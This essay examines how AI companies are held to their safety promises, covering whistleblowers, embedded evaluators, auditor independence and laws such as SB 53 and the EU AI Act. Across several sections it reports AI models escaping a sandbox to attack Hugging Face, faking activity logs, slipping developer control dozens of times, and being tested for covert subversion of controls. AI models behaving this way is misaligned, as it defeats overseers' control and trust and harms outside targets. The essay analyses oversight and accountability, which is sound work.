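The emails are good evidence that the executives knew about the concern, but they don't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the models. Some hindsight is also involved, because staff at a large company raise many worries and newspapers report the ones that come true. Even so, these employees identified the right weakness months in advance, which no outside reader of OpenAI's system cards could have done.

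SB 53 might not have made much difference, because the two employees wrote to executives directly. The law's duties to send monthly updates and inform the directors apply only to reports made through the anonymous channel.

It is also uncertain whether the directors would have acted. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the matter who described complaints about security that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Staff raised them with senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. Elana Widmann, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

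Warnings seem to carry more weight once the public has seen what happens when a company ignores them. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Embarrassment over the attack may have prompted this change after years of complaints had failed to. In late September, OpenAI also decided against releasing a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

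### Why employees often stay silent

OpenAI no longer uses its old exit agreement, but owning shares can still make employees hesitate to report problems. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a scandal cuts the company's value by 5%, and so does every colleague with a similar holding.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because much of what employees know really is secret. According to The Information, AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. That argument is strongest against public disclosure, since a report to a regulator or a board needn't expose anything to competitors.

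Employees also see only part of the company. Most of Google's staff learned of Dragonfly from the press, and a tester on one model may know nothing about the next. Tighter access to sensitive work makes theft harder but leaves fewer people who could notice a broken promise. At OpenAI, some of the staff who complained to leaders about security thought too many colleagues could see sensitive projects, because most of the company's code was stored together. OpenAI says it stores its most sensitive work separately, with strict access controls.

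It also weakens anonymity. If only four people knew that a team had skipped a test, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it can narrow the source to those four.

Three dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has retaliated. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said OpenAI had used pretexts to fire them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI brought in to examine the attack. He wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him and put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the company had fired her for opening an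 executive's email, which she had once had access to for work.

OpenAI denied all of this. It said the three had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has given few details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

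The effect on colleagues may be much the same either way. The three warned that their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking openly, and an employee who hears both accounts may decide it is safer to say less to evaluators. SB 53 offers little reassurance because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in.

Employees who act in large numbers have some protection from retaliation. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and no company could easily fire all of its employees who signed. A mass letter works for general demands, but usually only a handful of people know that a team skipped a particular test, so they have less of this protection if they report it.

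Finally, a written warning can also be used as evidence against the company. If a model harms someone, the victim's lawyers can ask a court for the company's internal messages, and an email to managers about poor monitoring would show that they knew. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer staff to raise concerns by phone or through lawyers, so that the company can try to keep the exchange confidential.

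The limited evidence suggests that companies worry too much about the legal risk of collecting internal reports. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, but it still counts against the idea that collecting reports is legally reckless. The risk comes from receiving a warning and not acting on it, so a company can protect itself either by acting on warnings or by making sure it receives none. SB 53 makes it harder for the largest developers to avoid receiving warnings, because it requires them to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

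## Who checks the reports, and how independent are the checkers?

Employees who know that a company's report is wrong often have good reasons to keep quiet, which makes outside checkers important. In the autumn of 2026, some of these checkers moved into AI companies' offices. Anthropic gave workspace to six people from METR, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The signers of the White House accord must also hire auditors by the end of December.

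How far a reader should trust such a checker depends on who chose it, who pays it, what it can see, what standard it applies, whether the company can edit or delay its findings, and whether anyone outside the company reads them. One bad answer can outweigh several good ones. For example, an auditor needs both access to the evidence and the right to publish without the company's permission, because either one is of little use to the public without the other.

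### Who chooses and pays

In all the new arrangements, the company chooses its own checker. Anthropic set itself some limits in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit that takes donations, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. But six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research.

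Anthropic's other large partner is a business, the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client, but the manager who runs the evaluation team and has to sign off on its findings probably couldn't.

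An evaluator can also depend on a company that doesn't pay it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and approves each person Transluce sends. The pilot lasts six weeks, and the two plan to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. Transluce will therefore be writing up its findings at about the same time as it negotiates for better access, which is what evaluators most want and only the company can give.

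Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

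The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave. The point about friendships is also fair, although the field is so small that excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company would exclude many of the experts. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, such as its criticism of the February risk report. This is decent evidence of independence, though outsiders can't know whether METR has softened other findings.

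### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator licenses the auditors, but under the traditional system each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

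Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
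- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors were falsifying them.

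Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment hadn't changed the pollution limits, but the plants had lost an easy way to hide violations from a regulator that could punish them. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

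Under the White House accord, each company will pick and pay its own auditors, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's old system. The obvious remedy is to have companies pay into a common fund, have someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The Gujarat experiment can't show which of these changes matters most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Adopting only the common fund, which is probably the easiest change for companies to accept, would therefore be risky.

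The comparison with AI fails in three important ways. Particulate emissions can be measured in standard units against a legal limit, and an engineer can return to the same chimney a week later and measure them again. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether a model deceives its developers. Gujarat's audits also went to a regulator that could shut a plant, whereas the accord's auditors report to a board. Finally, random assignment requires a large pool of auditors, and only a handful of organisations can currently assess a frontier developer.

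Some of these differences probably make outright fraud less likely in AI. METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names and would suffer badly if caught inventing a result, whereas Gujarat's auditors mostly had little public reputation to protect. An AI auditor who wants to keep a client is more likely to choose an easy test or soften the wording of a finding, which a second team would find harder to detect than a false number.

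### What the checker can see

When METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, it relied on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR could ask for more information but couldn't look for it independently. Employee-like access is meant to change this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

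OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The programme that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November has four assessors, each with an agreed scope:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
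- **METR** will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

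Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI runs it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

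The restrictions on talking to staff may matter most. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't discuss a skipped test with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. Staff may also remember that, whatever its reason, OpenAI had just fired the researcher who was METR's technical contact.

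OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A cautious start is defensible because an outsider with unrestricted access to the company's systems is a security risk. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators should see at least as much as the developer's own staff see when they assess the same risk, which is a reasonable minimum. OpenAI already trusts those employees with the information, so to justify showing evaluators less, it would have to explain why a vetted outsider on its own premises is more dangerous.

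### What counts as passing

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with hundreds of pages of rules, but AI has nothing similar. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

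Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out an approach in which the developer must state a claim and Apollo then tries to disprove it. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this approach. One claim it will test is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. That is a good claim to audit, because a single clear counterexample in the records would refute it.

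Failing to find a counterexample shows much less than finding one. Suppose one in every 10,000 records of a model's work contains an attempt at subversion, and the assessors read 5,000 records chosen at random. Even if they recognise every attempt they see, they have a 61% chance of seeing none. They would have to read about 30,000 records to reduce that chance to 5%. A finding of "no evidence of subversion" therefore means little unless the assessors publish how many records they examined and how they chose them.

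Assessors have a common standard for describing their working conditions, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to report on these conditions, which should help readers compare assessments. But a company could give its assessors excellent working conditions and still have an unsafe model.

The accord's auditors have an even looser brief, since they check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. It is also unclear how much they must examine. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. If they do, several small projects with separate scopes may count as the external audit, and nobody would have to examine the controls outside those scopes.

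### The website seal that pointed the wrong way

A certificate based on a weak standard can mislead people more than no certificate would. In the 2000s, websites could pay the company TRUSTe an annual fee to display its privacy seal. Benjamin Edelman tested what the seal was worth in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

Edelman compared sites that had the seal with those that didn't, using a list of more than half a million popular websites. He judged their trustworthiness by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically. For example, it signed up with new email addresses to see which sites sent spam, and downloaded programs to see which contained spyware. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the others (5.4% compared with 2.5%).

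The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so simple, harmless hobby pages that never buy seals don't fully explain it. The Better Business Bureau's rival seal, which had tougher requirements, did not show the same pattern.

TRUSTe's seal probably didn't make any site worse. Edelman argues that a seal is most valuable to sites that visitors have reason to doubt, and that TRUSTe checked too little to keep such sites out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to conduct, and the company settled.

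This suggests asking AI auditors how many clients they have failed. An auditor who has never failed anyone may have excellent clients, but the certificate doesn't help buyers tell good companies from bad ones. The comparison is weak for the largest developers. Google is well known without a seal, and if all six signers of the accord hire auditors, having one won't distinguish the careful companies from the careless. The comparison fits better for the thousands of smaller firms that sell AI products to schools and hospitals. A little-known firm with a poor product would have a strong incentive to buy an "independently audited" badge if one were cheap and easy to get.

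SiteAdvisor's tests also covered spam and spyware, while the seal was about privacy policies, so TRUSTe could fairly say that it had never certified what Edelman measured. But most visitors wouldn't have known that. Similarly, a hospital that sees "audited" on an AI product may not ask which part the auditor examined.

### Who can edit or delay the findings

Companies have a legitimate reason to read a report before the public does, since it may describe a flaw they haven't fixed yet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software researchers have a similar custom, often giving a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. A fixed deadline matters because without one a company can keep delaying publication by saying the repair is nearly finished.

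The agreements also let companies remove information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require what it describes as narrow redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's agreement also rules out publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI's models were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found warning signs of a similar attack, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

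Under another unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was off for a weekend and the logs don't show this, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it did and explain how this limits the conclusions.

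Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. The right is valuable because it lets readers see when the company has withheld information.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The company |
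| Money and facilities | Equipment and workspace from Anthropic | Tools and computing from OpenAI | No fee; computing, devices and workspace from OpenAI | Fee from the company |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models and records, and approved staff, for four months | Selected models and tests, for six weeks | Up to the company |
| Standard | None agreed | Four claims about subversion | Quality of OpenAI's own tests | Controls work "as intended" |
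| Company's edits | Redactions, no veto | Redactions; must confirm what staff say | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | No limits set |
| Published | Yes | Two reports | One report, on released models | Not required |

### What METR found at Anthropic

It is too early to judge OpenAI's assessors by their findings. Transluce was due to start work in early December, and Apollo's four months will probably end in the spring. METR's work at Anthropic has already produced an important finding, but there is a dispute about whether anyone can check it.

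The dispute is over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of its main indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

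The public statement was the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions, and only someone who had read both could have pointed this out.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

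METR could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert reading the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

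The redactions don't look narrow, although the assessment may have run under different terms from those Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but readers have to rely on METR to judge whether it justifies so many redactions. METR (2025) did comment on this in its review of Anthropic's first such report, finding the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

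Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

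Better access can therefore make a report harder for outsiders to check. When METR worked from public documents, anyone could repeat its reasoning. Inside Anthropic, it sees much better evidence, but much of that evidence is secret, so the public ends up trusting METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, but it makes METR's funding and friendships matter much more than they did two years ago.

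### Fifteen years of assessments at the Global Network Initiative

Technology companies have tried confidential assessments before. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, after an outcry over American internet companies' dealings with China's government. Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when a government demands data or censorship, and they accept an independent assessment every two or three years.

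The company chooses an assessor, typically a law or accounting firm, from a GNI-approved list and pays the fee. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and examines real cases, such as how the company handled a police request for someone's emails. The company can withhold trade secrets, legally privileged material and anything the law forbids it to reveal.

The assessor's report then goes to the GNI's board, where company representatives sit alongside human rights groups, investors and academics. The board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to implement the principles and improving over time. The GNI publishes the decision with a general account of the assessors' findings, often without naming the company involved in a case. It doesn't publish the assessors' full reports.

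Every company passed in the rounds that the GNI published in 2014, 2016 and 2020. They may all have deserved to, since a company that expected to fail could stay out. But "good faith" is a lenient standard, and when every company passes, the results do little to help users choose between members.

The most damaging criticism of the GNI came from its own members. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency was collecting from internet companies. American law barred the companies from discussing many of the demands for this data, even with their assessors. An assessor could review dozens of ordinary police requests, honestly conclude that the company handled them well, and never learn of the largest demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned that October because it could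 no longer vouch for the process. A human rights centre at New York University left in 2016, also unhappy with how the GNI held companies to account.

AI assessors face a similar problem with models outside their agreed scope, although here the secrecy is mostly the companies' own choice.

At the GNI, people from human rights groups independent of the companies hear the confidential results and vote on them, a useful safeguard that the new AI arrangements mostly lack. Anthropic has told Parliament that it can't hand over METR's full evidence, but it could show the evidence to a small panel of outside experts under the same duty of secrecy. The panel could then tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic had good reason to redact it.

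## What does the law add to a voluntary pledge?

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge or turns away an auditor risks little more than bad press. The law can add to the consequences in two ways. A regulator can punish a false promise to the public as deception, or lawmakers can require the report itself, whether or not the company promised one.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that this mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The same standard applies to promises a company makes voluntarily.

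The FTC's long dispute with Facebook began with changes the company made in 2009. Facebook altered its settings so that information some users had marked as private, such as their list of friends, became public. It also charged app developers for a "Verified Apps" badge, which indicated to users that Facebook had checked an app's security. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had checked these apps no more than any others.

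Facebook settled without a fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. The final order, issued in 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. The FTC can fine a company for breaking such an order. In 2018 the press revealed that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order by misleading users about their control over their data, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before.

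The FTC punished Facebook heavily, but ten years after the company first broke its promises. The outside assessments don't seem to have helped much. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired, found Facebook's privacy controls effective over the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica since December 2015.

AI pledges are harder for the FTC to enforce. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments made them to governments, so the FTC would have to show that breaking them was likely to mislead customers and affect what they bought. Many pledges are also too vague to be false. And since deception law mostly applies to what a company has said, a company that publishes nothing about its testing is fairly safe from it.

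### California's case against OpenAI

States have deception laws too, and California is now using one against an AI developer's safety claims. In August 2026, several states warned OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and other laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued it on 16 November.

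According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. The complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and on nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public.

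OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The state says OpenAI admitted during the investigation to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing, which no system card had disclosed. But the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. Even an investigator with subpoena power may have to go to court to get the records.

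In the same month, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks changes to the companies' conduct rather than money.

### Requiring the report

California also has a law of the second type, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved in the assessments.

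This deadline removes much of the uncertainty in the voluntary pledges. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, and said the release was experimental. Under SB 53, a developer must publish the report when it makes a model available for others to use. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but Google would have found it hard to argue that this exemption covered hundreds of millions of free users.

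SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The company, not the state, decides which tests to run, publishes its decision, and can then face a penalty for not following it.

The law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The exemption would probably cover a mistake like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it called the risk from its models "very low" without realising that its bioweapon filters were off on some platforms. That seems fair, but it also means a company is less likely to be penalised for a gap in its safeguards if it never looked for one.

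Much of the information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't get any of these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies shared with lawmakers may be redacted to protect trade secrets. From 2027, the office will write a yearly incident summary that doesn't identify companies.

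Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved the assessments of internal models out of public view, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier version also required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not.

### The attack that didn't need a report

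OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this exclusion covers OpenAI's test.

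That isn't obvious from the text. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so someone could argue that this was the fourth kind of incident. But the state would still have to show the higher risk of catastrophe, and its own official has said the attack fell short. Apparently, a company can lose control of its agents many times without having to file an incident report with California, as long as nobody gets hurt.

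An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, might have worked better. It would have required yearly outside audits, and Wiener believes it would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 may also have given the public some false security. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it.

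### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline than California does, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has happened. But it defines an incident in almost the same words as SB 53, so a company that attacked another firm during testing might still not have to report it.

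New York's more useful addition is probably a dedicated office within its financial regulator. Large developers must register with the office and share its costs, but they don't choose who supervises them. The office can also consider requiring further reports, including information after an incident, without a new law. Its powers could matter more than the fines, which lawmakers cut by 90% before the law took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

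Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor to review their compliance every year, starting in 2028. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) adds that they must publish the results. The White House accord also requires an audit but lets companies keep the findings private.

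According to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. But the developer picks and hires the auditor, just as polluting factories in Gujarat picked and hired their own auditors before the experiment there.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more than the American laws but makes less of it public. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

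A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signers send the Commission their full safety framework and a report on each model by the time they release it. They publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce severe risks. With some exceptions, they must bring in independent evaluators. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

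OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does. So signing mainly makes it easier to comply with a law that applies anyway.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to withdraw a model. By early December it had not fined any developer under these powers, which isn't surprising after only four months. Attacks like the one on Hugging Face are a likely source of dispute, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

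| Law | Public | Sent to the authority | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | No outside auditor; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | No outside auditor; state office reviews incidents, attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
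| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Safety practices; audit results | Safety incidents | Auditor hired by the developer, from 2028; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | Commission, or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

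### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

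OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests.

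Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the framework's wording clear and thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. He has a point about the timing, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI therefore had a simple way to fix unclear wording. If a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its framework meant, readers can't rely on the framework before then.

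Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No company seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. Still, a California court could reject OpenAI's reading of its framework, whereas no outsider could overrule the company in 2025 when it decided that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report.

### How a European pledge became law

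The EU has turned one technology pledge into something close to a legal duty. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising groups signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation. Their promises included cutting off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, labelling political adverts and closing fake accounts. Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

Before the 2019 European elections, the three largest platforms reported to the Commission every month, and the Commission published its complaints about what was missing. Facebook's first monthly report gave no results for its checks on where adverts appeared, and Twitter's gave no figures on this. Google gave figures for each country, but they didn't distinguish adverts blocked for disinformation from those blocked for other reasons. In 2020 the Commission concluded that signers applied the code unevenly, and that it lacked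 shared definitions and proper measures of success.

A stronger version of the code in 2022 had 44 commitments and a common reporting form, and the largest platforms were to report every six months. The form made poor reports much easier to spot. In February 2023 the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's report for its lack of data, and that May Twitter left the code.

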